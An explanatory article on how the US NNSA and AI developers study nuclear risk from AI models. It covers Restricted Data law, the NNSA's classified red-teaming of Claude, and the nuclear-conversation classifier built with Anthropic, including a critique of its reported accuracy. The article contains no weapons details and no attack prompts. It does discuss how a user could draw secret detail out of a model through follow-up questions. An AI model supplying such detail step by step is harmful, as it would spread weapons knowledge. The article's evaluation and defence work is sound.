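# How AI developers and nuclear security agencies work together to study AI risk

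## What are nuclear security agencies, and how did AI developers come to work with them?

A nuclear security agency is a government body that looks after a country's nuclear weapons, or keeps nuclear material and weapons knowledge away from people who would misuse them. In the United States, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy, does both.

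Since 2024 the NNSA and its laboratories have worked with AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The work with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with the fairly narrow question of whether a chatbot could give someone dangerous knowledge about nuclear weapons. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has worked mostly with the laboratories that design the weapons, whose scientists want the models largely for their own research.

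### What the NNSA does

The NNSA's history goes back to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. Congress set up the agency in its present form in 2000, according to the NNSA. It has more than 65,000 federal and contract employees at laboratories, plants and other sites, according to its 2024 publication *The National Nuclear Security Administration at a Glance*.

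Its biggest job is the stockpile, the country's store of nuclear warheads. This involves more than maintenance, though people often describe it that way. The agency's legal mission, in the unofficial copy on Congress.wiki, includes the ability to "design, produce, and test" weapons. In 2026 the NNSA reorganised to design and produce weapons faster, and Arms Control Today's *U.S. Moves to Speed Nuclear Design, Weapon Production* puts the new programme's proposed budget at $499 million for fiscal 2027.

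Non-proliferation is the effort to stop more states and groups from getting nuclear weapons. According to the NNSA's *Missions*, the agency tries to prevent the spread of both the materials and the knowledge needed for a weapon. The concern about knowledge brings AI models into its field. But most of the work has nothing to do with computers. The NNSA's *Nuclear Security* mentions reducing the amount of weapons-usable material around the world, promoting safeguards on civil material, developing technology to verify nuclear agreements, and training officials to recognise sensitive goods.

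The NNSA also works on counterterrorism and emergency response. Its specialists study nuclear devices that terrorists might improvise and foreign weapons that have gone missing, and the same programme manages the Nuclear Emergency Support Team, according to the Future of Life Institute's profile of the agency. NNSA response teams go out dozens of times a year, usually to check for radioactive material, and they work at presidential inaugurations and the Super Bowl.

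One NNSA budget account funds three offices, which handle non-proliferation, counterterrorism and counterproliferation, and emergency operations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations for Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation*. When the tests of Claude became public, Wendin Smith, whose post covered counterterrorism and counterproliferation, spoke for the NNSA, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*. So testing AI models is probably the responsibility of the staff who deal with terrorist devices, not those who look after the warheads.

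The NNSA requested $32.80 billion for fiscal 2027 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Of this, $27.44 billion, or about 84%, would go to nuclear weapons. Non-proliferation and counterterrorism together would get only $2.39 billion, about the same as the NNSA's programme for the Navy's nuclear reactors.

The people who design bombs and the people who try to stop bombs work in one agency because they draw on the same expertise. In its budget request for 2026, the Department of Energy (2025) explained that the non-proliferation and counterterrorism programmes use the science behind the stockpile, for example to assess foreign weapons programmes and possible terrorist devices. A person who has spent a career on warheads can judge whether a stranger's design would work, and also whether a chatbot's answer is wrong, harmless or dangerous. Very few people outside the agency can judge such answers.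 The agency's administrator, Brandon Williams (2026), told the House Armed Services Committee that people too often present the two missions as rivals.

### The Department of Energy and the weapons laboratories

The NNSA's "semi-autonomous" status is based on its founding statute, which makes it a "separately organized agency" inside the Department of Energy, according to the text on govinfo. The Secretary of Energy still sets its policy. Under OpenJurist's *42 USC 7144*, the Secretary may also send department officials from outside the NNSA to review its programmes and make recommendations to the Secretary.

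The department has 17 national laboratories, according to Williams, as cited in *NNSA's Brandon Williams Urges Faster AI Procurement Under Genesis Mission* (Jamison, 2026). Most do civilian science. Three of them, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, work on nuclear weapons for the NNSA and are called the weapons laboratories. These three also do much other work, including biology and the protection of power grids, which is why a nuclear weapons laboratory can be involved in a study of AI and germs.

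Contractors run all three laboratories. Triad National Security runs Los Alamos, for example (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2024). This matters for reading announcements because headlines tend to call both the agency and its laboratories "the government". Anthropic's partnership is with the NNSA itself, a federal agency, with help from the department's laboratories, while OpenAI made its agreements with laboratories that a contractor manages for the agency.

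The NNSA is also separate from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates the civilian nuclear sector. The commission has its own plans for AI, but FedScoop's *US nuclear security agency seeks information on AI for national security* points out that the NNSA is likely to have different concerns because it is in charge of the stockpile.

### Three jobs under one name

The phrase "nuclear security" covers three different jobs, and it's easy to slide from one to another.

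In everyday use, "nuclear security" means protecting nuclear material and facilities with guards, locks, secure transport and equipment to catch smugglers. The NNSA has its own federal agents who move weapons and special nuclear material (roughly, plutonium and enriched uranium), according to a Department of Energy web page archived in 2008.

Theft of nuclear weapons knowledge can be harder to notice than theft of a physical object, because a person can copy a design without removing the original. US law has a special category for such information, Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. When the NNSA tests an AI model, it is mostly working to keep weapons knowledge secret. The fear is that the model will explain this knowledge to users, and it could do so for any number of people.

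Stockpile work means maintaining the weapons. In this work, "safety" means that a warhead must not go off by accident, and "security" means that nobody may use it without authorization. Using an AI model for this work may make a warhead more reliable without showing whether chatbots spread secrets.

Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* covers a January 2025 agreement, part of which supports a programme to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons worldwide. OpenAI was mostly supplying models to the laboratories, though a reader could easily take "nuclear weapon safety" to mean that it was having its models tested for nuclear risk.

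### Terms from AI testing

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Claude 3 Sonnet, the first model the NNSA tested, was a frontier model in early 2024 but is far less capable than today's frontier models.

Red-teaming means testing a system by having experts try to make it do harm. In nuclear red-teaming, specialists question a model much as someone trying to build a bomb might, then judge its answers.

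A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories. Anthropic compares its own to an email spam filter, but for worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. Semafor's *Anthropic develops anti-nuke AI tool* (2025) gave talk about building nuclear reactors as an example of what the classifier would block, but Anthropic says it treats discussion of nuclear energy, medicine and policy as harmless.

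Uplift is how much an AI model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the other means the person has. A model that only repeats a library book gives no uplift to someone who can borrow the book. Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory used the word in 2024 when they reported that an earlier evaluation had found "mild uplift" from ChatGPT-4 in providing information relevant to biological threats. That evaluation used written tasks, and Los Alamos noted that doing well on paper isn't the same as doing well at a laboratory bench.

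The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with their developers. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, work to measure and improve the security of AI systems. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes giving both access to models at several stages of development. CAISI deals with AI in general, while the NNSA provides the nuclear knowledge.

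Some official pages now use the term "super intelligence" where they used to use "artificial intelligence". An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to make the change. ExecutiveGov's *DOE, NIH, Biohub Sign Pact on Biology Super Intelligence* reports that the order's definition covers the same technologies as before, so the new term does not mean a more powerful kind of AI.

### How the work developed

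The main steps came within about two and a half years:

- **April 2024:** the NNSA began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, which Axios reported that November.
- **July 2024:** Los Alamos announced a study with OpenAI of how far a model helps people with laboratory tasks in biology.
- **January 2025:** OpenAI agreed to provide its models to scientists at the three weapons laboratories.
- **August 2025:** Anthropic announced the classifier that it had built with the NNSA.
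- **November 2025:** the Trump administration launched the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science and national security work with AI and the national laboratories.
- **June 2026:** President Trump signed an order that asked developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that officials had a confidential framework for this by the start of August.

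When the tests of Claude became public shortly after the 2024 election, Axios asked whether such partnerships would survive the change of president. The NNSA partnership did, and the new administration added much bigger plans.

The NNSA had experts who could recognise a dangerous answer, while the companies had the models and were spending at a rate the government could not match. Williams said in mid-2026 that the agency had been the leading customer for high-performance computing for 30 years because of its simulations of nuclear explosions, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. With AI, it now has to keep up with industry. That summer the agency approved its first cloud system for secret and restricted data, which it set up with Amazon's cloud business.

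### Studying AI and using AI

An agency can study the risks of AI, use AI for its own work, or do both. The two activities have different aims and different measures of success.

The Department of Energy's *AI* describes how the NNSA both uses AI and studies its risks. The agency uses AI programs in place of slow simulations of the stockpile, to create digital copies of existing weapons and predict how they will age, and to search large amounts of data for signs of secret nuclear activity abroad. It also leads the US government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk.

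Most of the steps since 2024 were clearly either for studying AI risk or for using AI. The red-teaming of Claude and the classifier were for studying risk, as was the 2024 work by Los Alamos and OpenAI, although its subject was biology. The January 2025 agreement is mainly about use. It includes a little study of risk, since OpenAI promised that staff with security clearances would review how the laboratories used its models and advise on safety. The Genesis Mission is nearly all use. Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of its projects, in fields such as fusion energy, nuclear fuel and critical minerals (Horwath, 2026, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission*).

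The laboratories also use AI in weapons design. In *This Is Not Your Father's Nuclear Flight Test Vehicle*, published in War on the Rocks in September 2026, Williams presented Aires Tide, a test vehicle that the laboratories developed with AI and 3D printing. It measures the conditions that a weapon would meet on the way to its target. Williams firmly distinguished between using AI to help design and build warheads, which he favours, and deciding to fire them, which he said belongs to the President alone. That distinction is sensible, but it is between two uses of AI, and a successful Aires Tide flight would not show whether the same kind of model would help a terrorist.

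Some cases really are mixed. In June 2026 a US official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly secure government computer systems within hours, during tests with intelligence agencies, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). The exercise gave the agencies a list of flaws to repair, and it also gave them a measurement of what the model can do. (The official added that finding a flaw within hours does not mean that the model could exploit it in that time.)

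The government and technology companies have both funded the use of AI models, but neither sum described here is for checking whether the models are dangerous. A 2025 law set aside $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI", according to the Department of Energy's 2027 budget request. Wilkinson (2026) reported in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google put $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits into the Genesis Mission's consortium in October 2026.

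Someone at the NNSA would naturally reply that they don't think this means an agency should stick to one activity, because people who work with a model every day learn where it fails.

An agency that depends on a company's models for its own work has a reason to stay on good terms with that company, even though it also has to report when those models fail a test.

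## Why do AI developers need a nuclear agency's help?

To judge whether a model's answer about nuclear weapons is dangerous, a tester has to know which facts are secret. Most people at an AI company don't know, and the law makes it hard for them to find out.

Suppose a tester without a security clearance asks a model a specific question about weapon design and gets a confidently worded answer. The answer could be wrong, correct but available in any university library, or correct and secret. A good physicist will probably recognise the publicly available material, but will have much more trouble telling a mistake from a secret, because she won't have read either in a book.

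Someone at an AI company can't simply ask a friend at a weapons laboratory to check a chatbot's answers. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), which contains the Department of Energy's rules on nuclear secrets, forbids people with access to such secrets to confirm whether something in the open literature is classified, or even whether it is accurate, because a comment would help others pick out the real secrets. A chatbot's answer may not count as "open literature", but a weapons scientist would be unwise to rely on that. The department also limits its classification guides, which list what is secret, to people who need them for their work. Even if the company wrote a good test, the answer key would contain secrets that the company couldn't lawfully keep on its ordinary computers.

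Anthropic said it went to the NNSA because information about nuclear weapons is so sensitive that a private company has difficulty evaluating the risks on its own. Other developers have the same problem, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), a research update from the companies' industry body. Without realistic information about threats, a company struggles to design tests or to decide what level of risk is too high.

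The Forum partly got around this by choosing topics that experts can discuss without going into weapon design. In 2025 it held workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of civilian facilities. That's a sensible way to make progress, though much of the information about a plant's weak points is sensitive too. Someone else still has to find out what a model can explain about the weapons themselves.

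### Restricted Data

According to *Security Classification of Information*, Congress carried the Manhattan Project's strict controls on information into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the protected information Restricted Data. The current definition covers "all data concerning" the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material, and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes data that the government has declassified or moved into another category. In the U.S. Code, "design" includes the research behind a drawing as well as the drawing.

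People call this information “born secret” because, unlike ordinary government secrets, it is secret without an official deciding to make it so. Zhang and Henderson, of Princeton University, explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that even an undergraduate working alone could produce some. If new information fits the definition, the department presumes it is Restricted Data until the Director of Classification rules on it.

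Read literally, the definition would make most nuclear engineering secret. But the department has released a great deal, and its rules include presumptions to guide officials. Officials normally treat as open basic physics and chemistry, civilian power reactors, and general descriptions of how plants make nuclear material. They normally treat as secret detailed weapon designs and the details of critical steps in making the material. So a general account of something is often open while a detailed account of it is secret, and a chatbot user could get from one to the other by asking follow-up questions.

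The government can declassify Restricted Data only if it finds that publication would pose no "undue risk to the common defense and security". Officials consider how widely known the information already is, whether it would help a foreign state or terrorists develop a weapon, and what the public would gain from it. If the data mainly concern the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense has to agree, and the President settles any dispute. Restricted Data are never declassified automatically on a set date, as other government secrets can be. A leak doesn't declassify them either, though a credible leak can lead officials to review their classification. An AI company therefore can't assume that a fact is safe to repeat just because its model found it on the internet.

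Mostly government employees, contractors' staff and members of the armed forces may see Restricted Data, and they need a clearance, training and a work-related reason. The U.S. Code allows other countries to receive the data only through formal agreements. An AI company can get clearances for some of its staff, and OpenAI already has cleared researchers. Clearances help the company talk to the agency, but cleared employees can't share what they learn with uncleared colleagues who train the models.

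The Department of Energy's rules may also change. Its *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set out a plan for them to expire on 13 July 2031 unless the Secretary of Energy extends them. The department promised to withdraw the plan if it drew significant objections. The Atomic Energy Act would stay in force either way.

### The Progressive case

A model that has never seen a classified document might still work out a secret from public ones. The department's rules let officials classify a statement that joins two unclassified facts, or a large collection of individually harmless pieces of information, if the combination reveals more than the parts do.

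Howard Morland, a freelance writer, used interviews and public sources to write an article for a magazine called *The Progressive* about how a hydrogen bomb works. On 27 February 1979 the magazine sent a copy to the Department of Energy and asked it to verify the technical content. An AI company makes much the same request when it asks the NNSA to look at a model's answers. The department replied that a significant part of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine refused, and the government sued on 8 March, according to Judge Warren's opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979).

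The magazine's lawyers argued that any diligent person could find the same facts, and that other countries already had them or could get them. They also cited the constitutional protection of the press, which makes it very hard for the government to stop a publication in advance. The government's lawyers argued that some of the article had never appeared anywhere, and that the danger came from explaining certain ideas together for the first time, even if the separate pieces were public.

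The physicist Hans Bethe supported the government. He testified in writing that he didn't believe scientists outside the weapons programmes knew the design that Morland described. Experts on both sides accepted that the article was accurate, according to EBSCO, but disagreed about whether it would do harm.

Judge Robert Warren first offered mediation by a panel that would include weapons scientists and media representatives. The Federation of American Scientists had prompted the idea, and had warned that similar conflicts could arise over other technologies such as genetic engineering. When the offer failed, Warren sided with the government and issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, a court order that blocked publication until the case could be decided in full.

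Warren thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He didn't consider it a do-it-yourself guide, because building the bomb takes a large industry and many skilled people. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising which public facts mattered and asking the right questions about them, which made the finished article more useful to a weapons programme than its sources alone.

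He then compared the two mistakes he could make. Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, while wrongly ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". I think he relied too heavily on this comparison, because it would justify stopping almost any publication if nobody has to estimate how likely annihilation is.

The government later dropped the case, and the article appeared in the magazine's November 1979 issue, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. The usual explanation is that a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, had meanwhile printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, with much of the same information, so the injunction no longer kept much secret.

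### What the case leaves open for AI

The government dropped the case, so no appeals court ruled on it. Zhang and Henderson note that Warren's decision isn't binding, but they still use it to argue that a model's output could break the law even if the model drew only on public sources. Their argument is plausible, but several of its steps are uncertain.

It isn't clear when a private company's information becomes secret. The "born secret" doctrine suggests that it is secret as soon as it exists. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy may classify privately generated information as Restricted Data. They must do so in writing and publish a notice, though the notice needn't reveal any details. A company could argue that its model's answer was not secret until one of them classified it. The government could reply that the classification only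 confirmed that the answer was already secret. This matters because a chatbot can give an answer to thousands of users long before any official reads it.

The same rules might already apply before a model's release. Any "person" who produces "matter" that may contain Restricted Data, and intends to make it public, must have the department review it first. "Person" includes a corporation and "matter" includes electronic data, so, read literally, the rule would require a company to submit its model for review if it suspected the model contained such data. But the rule makes most sense for documents, because an official can read them from start to finish, which nobody can do with a model.

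A company's liability would also depend on its state of mind. The Act punishes people who disclose Restricted Data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use the data to injure it or to help a foreign nation. Once Warren had found the magazine's article harmful, he readily accepted that the magazine had such a reason. Zhang and Henderson think that a court could treat an AI developer the same way, especially one that had publicly warned of the danger. Anthropic gave such a warning in October 2024, when it wrote that it was "substantially closer" to seeing real chemical, biological and nuclear risks from its models. If a court agreed with Zhang and Henderson, the companies that warned most openly would face the greatest legal risk. But a company could fairly argue in its defence that a general warning about future models is different from knowing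 that a particular answer contains a secret.

The model itself could be secret, as well as its answers. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, so that anyone can run it. Zhang and Henderson suggest that published weights might be "born secret" if users could extract nuclear secrets from them. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only the answers would be secret. Zhang and Henderson call the case of published weights especially urgent because a developer can't take them back. But the Trump administration told developers in August 2026 that it would not put open-weight models through its voluntary safety tests, according to The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*. Officials had designed those tests mainly for models with strong hacking skills, so a separate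 nuclear check would still be possible.

A court would also have trouble writing the order. The government wanted to delete specific passages from Morland's article, and everyone in the case could see which ones. A model can express the same idea in countless ways, so a judge would have to order the company to remove an ability or take the model off the market.

States may not be able to settle these questions. Zhang and Henderson think the federal Act could override state laws on nuclear information, such as parts of the AI safety bill that California's legislature passed in 2024. They want the federal government to publish clear thresholds for when a model raises a question of nuclear secrecy, and a process that smaller developers can use. Private conversations with officials might be enough for a handful of large companies, but a small company may not know which officials to contact.

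### What each side can supply

The NNSA mainly contributes specialists with security clearances, who can judge a model's answers. Their questions may contain secrets, so they need a secure place to ask them, and the agency has classified computers for this. Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it believed the NNSA tests were the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment.

The agency also knows about real attempts to get nuclear weapons. Under US law, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies jointly manage a category of classified information on foreign nuclear programmes, including those of "subnational groups". Someone who has studied those programmes knows where they ran into difficulty. A company can guess which of an AI model's answers would have helped those programmes, but it has no good way to check.

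The NNSA doesn't make frontier models. Experts pointed out in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) that the government led the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies lead in AI and officials have only limited influence over what they build. The agency needs a developer's permission to test a model before release. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to share unreleased models with the government (Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026), but the agreements were with CAISI, not the NNSA. The second model in the NNSA's own 2024 pilot was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had already unveiled.

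The agency also can't fix the problems it finds. If a specialist marks an answer as dangerous, the company's engineers have to change the model or add a filter, then check that the filter doesn't block physics students' questions. Only the company sees enough ordinary conversations to do this well. For example, Anthropic could run the classifier it built with the NNSA on real Claude traffic, which an agency working alone could not do.

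At the Federation's roundtable in February 2026, participants said that policymakers often don't know enough about current models to write precise rules, and that AI developers often don't understand nuclear operations. They mostly discussed AI in military systems, but the same lack of knowledge could undermine a test of a chatbot. A weapons physicist who asks one careful question may miss what a persistent user could get from the model in an afternoon, and an AI engineer may get a long answer without noticing which sentence in it is important.

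### What the companies and the agency want

The companies have given public reasons for working with the nuclear agencies. Marina Favaro, who led national security policy at Anthropic, told Axios that developers need the government's expertise to evaluate certain risks, and that the work would help them build stronger safeguards. According to Engadget, OpenAI described its agreement with the weapons laboratories as part of a long tradition of cooperation between government and industry, and called its support for nuclear security work "critical" to its commitment to national security. These reasons may not be the whole explanation, because the companies also have interests that they don't mention.

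Government contracts are the most obvious motive. The week before the NNSA tests became public, Anthropic announced a partnership with Palantir and Amazon to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. OpenAI had deals with the Treasury and NASA. A model that has already run on a top secret system would probably be easier to sell to the next agency. The companies wanted contracts when they agreed to the tests, but it is an inference that they agreed in order to win them.

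Reporters have drawn similar inferences since. Engadget wrote that the laboratory deal was "apparently intended to curry favor" with the Trump administration, and noted that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had given $1 million towards the President's inauguration. The motive is the reporter's interpretation. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, August 2026) covered the companies' talks with the White House about safety measures, and its summary described the companies as pitching ideas "to keep federal contracts flowing". This links safety cooperation to contracts more directly, but it concerns the White House, not the NNSA.

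If Anthropic hoped that cooperation would win it favour with the US government, it has had little success. In June 2026 the administration ordered it to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, and the company responded by switching them off for all customers, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic said that the security concern didn't justify the order. It had also objected to how the US military would use its AI, which suggests that it cared about more than federal business.

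Developers may also want legal protection, though this too is an inference, since Anthropic's announcement of its work with the NNSA doesn't mention it. A developer would rather learn that its model reveals Restricted Data from a government expert than from a prosecutor after a user has published the answer. But the protection is incomplete, because once the expert has warned the developer, it can no longer claim that it had no reason to believe the answer was harmful. It would then have to fix the problem quickly or hold the model back.

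Working with a nuclear agency can also help a developer's reputation. Anthropic clearly wanted people to know about the tests. It gave the news to Axios first, and in 2025 it described the joint work as "first-of-its-kind" and as a way to make AI models more trustworthy. It didn't disclose the findings of the 2024 pilot, citing their sensitivity, and withholding them was probably unavoidable because nuclear secrets were involved. Still, this lets a company get public credit for being tested without publishing the results. I infer that this made the arrangement more attractive to Anthropic, but nothing the company has published shows that it was the reason for it.

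The NNSA's reasons are better documented, partly because it had instructions. The Atomic Energy Act makes it government policy to control the spread of Restricted Data. In October 2024, some months after the work with Anthropic began, President Biden also called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings. Wendin Smith of the NNSA said there was "a national security imperative" to find out whether AI outputs could pose nuclear or radiological risks, and that her agency's expertise suited it to the job.

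The agency may also have had other motives. Its laboratories were interested in using these models for their own research, and testing Claude gave government staff early experience of running a commercial model on a classified system. Smith told Axios that AI was "at the top of the agenda in so many of our conversations", which could mean that the NNSA didn't want to be left out of AI policy. One remark is weak evidence of that, though, and I put more weight on the legal duty.

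## How did the NNSA test Claude, and how does the resulting classifier work?

NNSA specialists spent about a year questioning Claude in a secure computing environment, then helped Anthropic build its nuclear classifier. Anthropic has published a fair amount about the classifier but almost nothing about what the specialists found.

### The tests of Claude

Anthropic's 2025 account of the classifier dates the partnership to April 2024, but its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with that model, dates the start of the "formal partnership" to February 2024. The most likely explanation is that the two sides reached an agreement in February and began testing in April, the month Axios gives for the first red-teaming of Claude 3 Sonnet.

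The NNSA's specialists couldn't test Claude on its public website because their questions might contain Restricted Data. According to Axios, Anthropic used its existing partnership with Amazon's cloud business to prepare Claude for government use. The model then ran in a Top Secret environment, meaning computers that the government has approved for information at its highest level of classification. There, the specialists could ask any question and compare Claude's answers with what they knew.

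The NNSA wanted to find out whether someone could misuse Claude to develop a nuclear weapon. In a pilot programme due to run through February 2025, it tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic wrote in August 2025 that the evaluations were continuing, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes the partnership as still in place in February 2026. Neither document names the models the NNSA tested after the pilot. It may have tested every new Claude model or only a few, and results from 2024 would be poor evidence about a model from 2026.

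Secrecy also limited what Anthropic could learn. In ordinary red-teaming, a company's engineers read the conversations and see which questions led to bad answers. The NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to the Opus 4.6 card, so an engineer might learn that a new model is more worrying than the last one without seeing a worrying answer. That makes it hard to fix the model itself, which may be part of why Anthropic and the NNSA went on to build a separate filter.

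Anthropic doesn't publish the results of the nuclear tests. The card's section on nuclear and radiological risk is five sentences long and contains no results, while its coverage of biological tests runs to about a dozen pages. Those pages report, for example, that people with access to the model did about twice as well in one trial as people without it, and that expert testers complained that the model presented plausible and implausible ideas with similar confidence.

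Neither Axios nor Anthropic's accounts of the partnership mention which version of Claude the NNSA tested, and the version affects what the results would mean. For many of its biological tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version, a copy of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests. The ordinary version might refuse a question that it could answer, so if the NNSA tested that version and found nothing alarming, the safeguards may simply have worked. The same result from a helpful-only version would suggest that the model lacked the knowledge.

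Anthropic told Axios in 2024 that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. It could do this without publishing anything. In its later accounts, Anthropic doesn't mention whether it shared the findings.

### How the two sides built the classifier

After the year of red-teaming, the NNSA used what its staff had learned to write a list of risk indicators, which are signs that a conversation may be about developing a weapon. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic's team.

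This avoided much of the secrecy problem, because a list of warning signs can be much less specific than an answer key. Similarly, a customs officer can learn which crates to open without learning how the equipment inside works.

A classifier built from such a list probably can't judge whether Claude's answer is right, because it sorts conversations by what they seem to be about. It would presumably give much the same label to a correct explanation of a weapon design and a confident but mistaken one. So the classifier can help Anthropic find people who are looking for weapons knowledge, but a flag doesn't show that they got any.

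Anthropic's Policy and Safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier. Engineers commonly do this either by giving the list to a language model as instructions and having it label each conversation, or by training a model on many labelled examples. Anthropic's description fits both methods. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reports that the company used synthetic prompts "to train and test" the classifier, which suggests the second. But the article doesn't clearly distinguish the prompts from the indicators, so it isn't strong evidence.

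Anthropic says the classifier gives scores, so it presumably flags conversations that score above some cut-off. A higher cut-off flags fewer students doing homework but misses more people seeking a weapon, so Anthropic has to accept some mistakes wherever it sets the cut-off.

The NNSA and Anthropic then had to check that the classifier worked, but the NNSA couldn't share classified knowledge and Anthropic couldn't share its users' private conversations. Anthropic called this the hardest part of the project.

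Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on made-up conversations. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, some concerning and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* cites an Anthropic spokesperson who put the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether the scores matched each prompt's expected label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier in response to their comments, and the two sides repeated the process.

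This was a clever way for two organisations to check a tool together when neither could share its files with the other, but it has a couple of weaknesses.

The NNSA supplied both the indicators and the example prompts. If the agency's staff overlooked some kind of dangerous conversation, it would probably be missing from both the classifier and the test, so the omission wouldn't lower the test score. Prompts written by weapons experts who had never seen the indicators would have been a tougher check.

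The repeated rounds could also have inflated the score. If Anthropic adjusted the classifier until it did well on a set of prompts and then reported its score on those same prompts, the score would overstate how well it handles new prompts. Developers usually avoid this by keeping back some examples until the end. Anthropic may have done so, but doesn't mention it in its account. It does call the testing preliminary.

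### What the 96% figure means

Anthropic published three results from the test:

- The classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts. This is its detection rate.
- It flagged none of the harmless prompts, so its measured false-positive rate was zero.
- It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. This is its accuracy, which headlines round to 96%.

The classifier labelled 5.2% of the harmful conversations as harmless. Axios originally reported the reverse, that it had labelled harmless conversations as harmful, and had to correct its article.

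The three percentages also give a rough idea of how Anthropic divided the test set. Call the harmful share of the prompts *p*. The classifier got 94.8% of those right and all of the rest, so its accuracy was 0.948*p* + (1 − *p*). Setting this equal to 0.962 gives *p* = 0.038/0.052, or about 0.73. So roughly 73% of the prompts were harmful and 27% were harmless. In a set of 300, that would mean about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or so, and about 81 harmless ones. (Rounding in the published figures could move the harmful share a couple of points either way.)

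That mix is sensible for testing whether a classifier recognises harmful prompts, because it includes plenty of them. But accuracy depends heavily on the mix, and in real use hardly anyone asks how to build a bomb. A useless classifier that flagged everything would have scored 73% on this test, while an equally useless one that flagged nothing would have scored 27%. The one that flagged nothing would be 99.999% accurate on a million real conversations of which ten were harmful.

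The zero also deserves some caution, because only about 80 harmless prompts lie behind it.

### A hypothetical million conversations

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company tests a classifier on 150 harmless prompts and it flags none of them. The classifier might still flag some harmless conversations. If its true false-positive rate were 2%, the chance of it flagging none of the 150 prompts would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event's true rate is about 3/*n*, which here is 3/150, or 2%.

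Now suppose that the company runs the classifier on a million conversations, ten of which are concerning. At a false-positive rate of 2%, it would wrongly flag about 20,000 conversations. If it catches 95% of the concerning ones, it would find nine or ten of them. Only about one in every 2,000 flagged conversations would be a real concern. The classifier's accuracy would still be about 98%, which is better than the 96.2% in Anthropic's test.

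This is the worst case that the test leaves plausible, and the true rate could be far lower. The example also probably overstates the number of false flags, because most of a million conversations would be about things like recipes and computer code, which a nuclear classifier should hardly ever flag. Anthropic describes nuclear conversations as rare. If only 10,000 of the million touched on nuclear subjects, and the classifier made mistakes only among those, the number of false flags would fall to about 200.

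| Hypothetical case | False flags | Concerning conversations found | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of a million harmless conversations | 20,000 | about 10 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 0.1% of a million harmless conversations | 1,000 | about 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 2% of 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations | 200 | about 10 | 1 in 21 |
| 0.1% of 10,000 harmless nuclear conversations | 10 | about 10 | 1 in 2 |

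In every row, the classifier catches the same share of concerning conversations and is at least 98% accurate. But the company would need a large team, or some other tool, to sort through the flagged conversations in the top row, while one person could sort through those in the bottom row in an afternoon.

Anthropic's own test had about 80 harmless prompts, so the same shortcut gives an upper bound of 3/80, or nearly 4%, about twice the rate in the example. Anthropic took the lack of false flags to suggest that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning", but a test with so few harmless prompts can't support that much confidence. A few thousand more would have been easy to generate, and 3,000 with no false flags would have lowered the upper bound to 0.1%.

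The detection rate is more reliable because it is based on about 220 prompts. Sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 91% to 97%. A bigger doubt is whether the prompts resemble real misuse. Anthropic says its synthetic data contained clear examples of harmful and harmless exchanges, but people trying to hide harmful intent are usually less clear.

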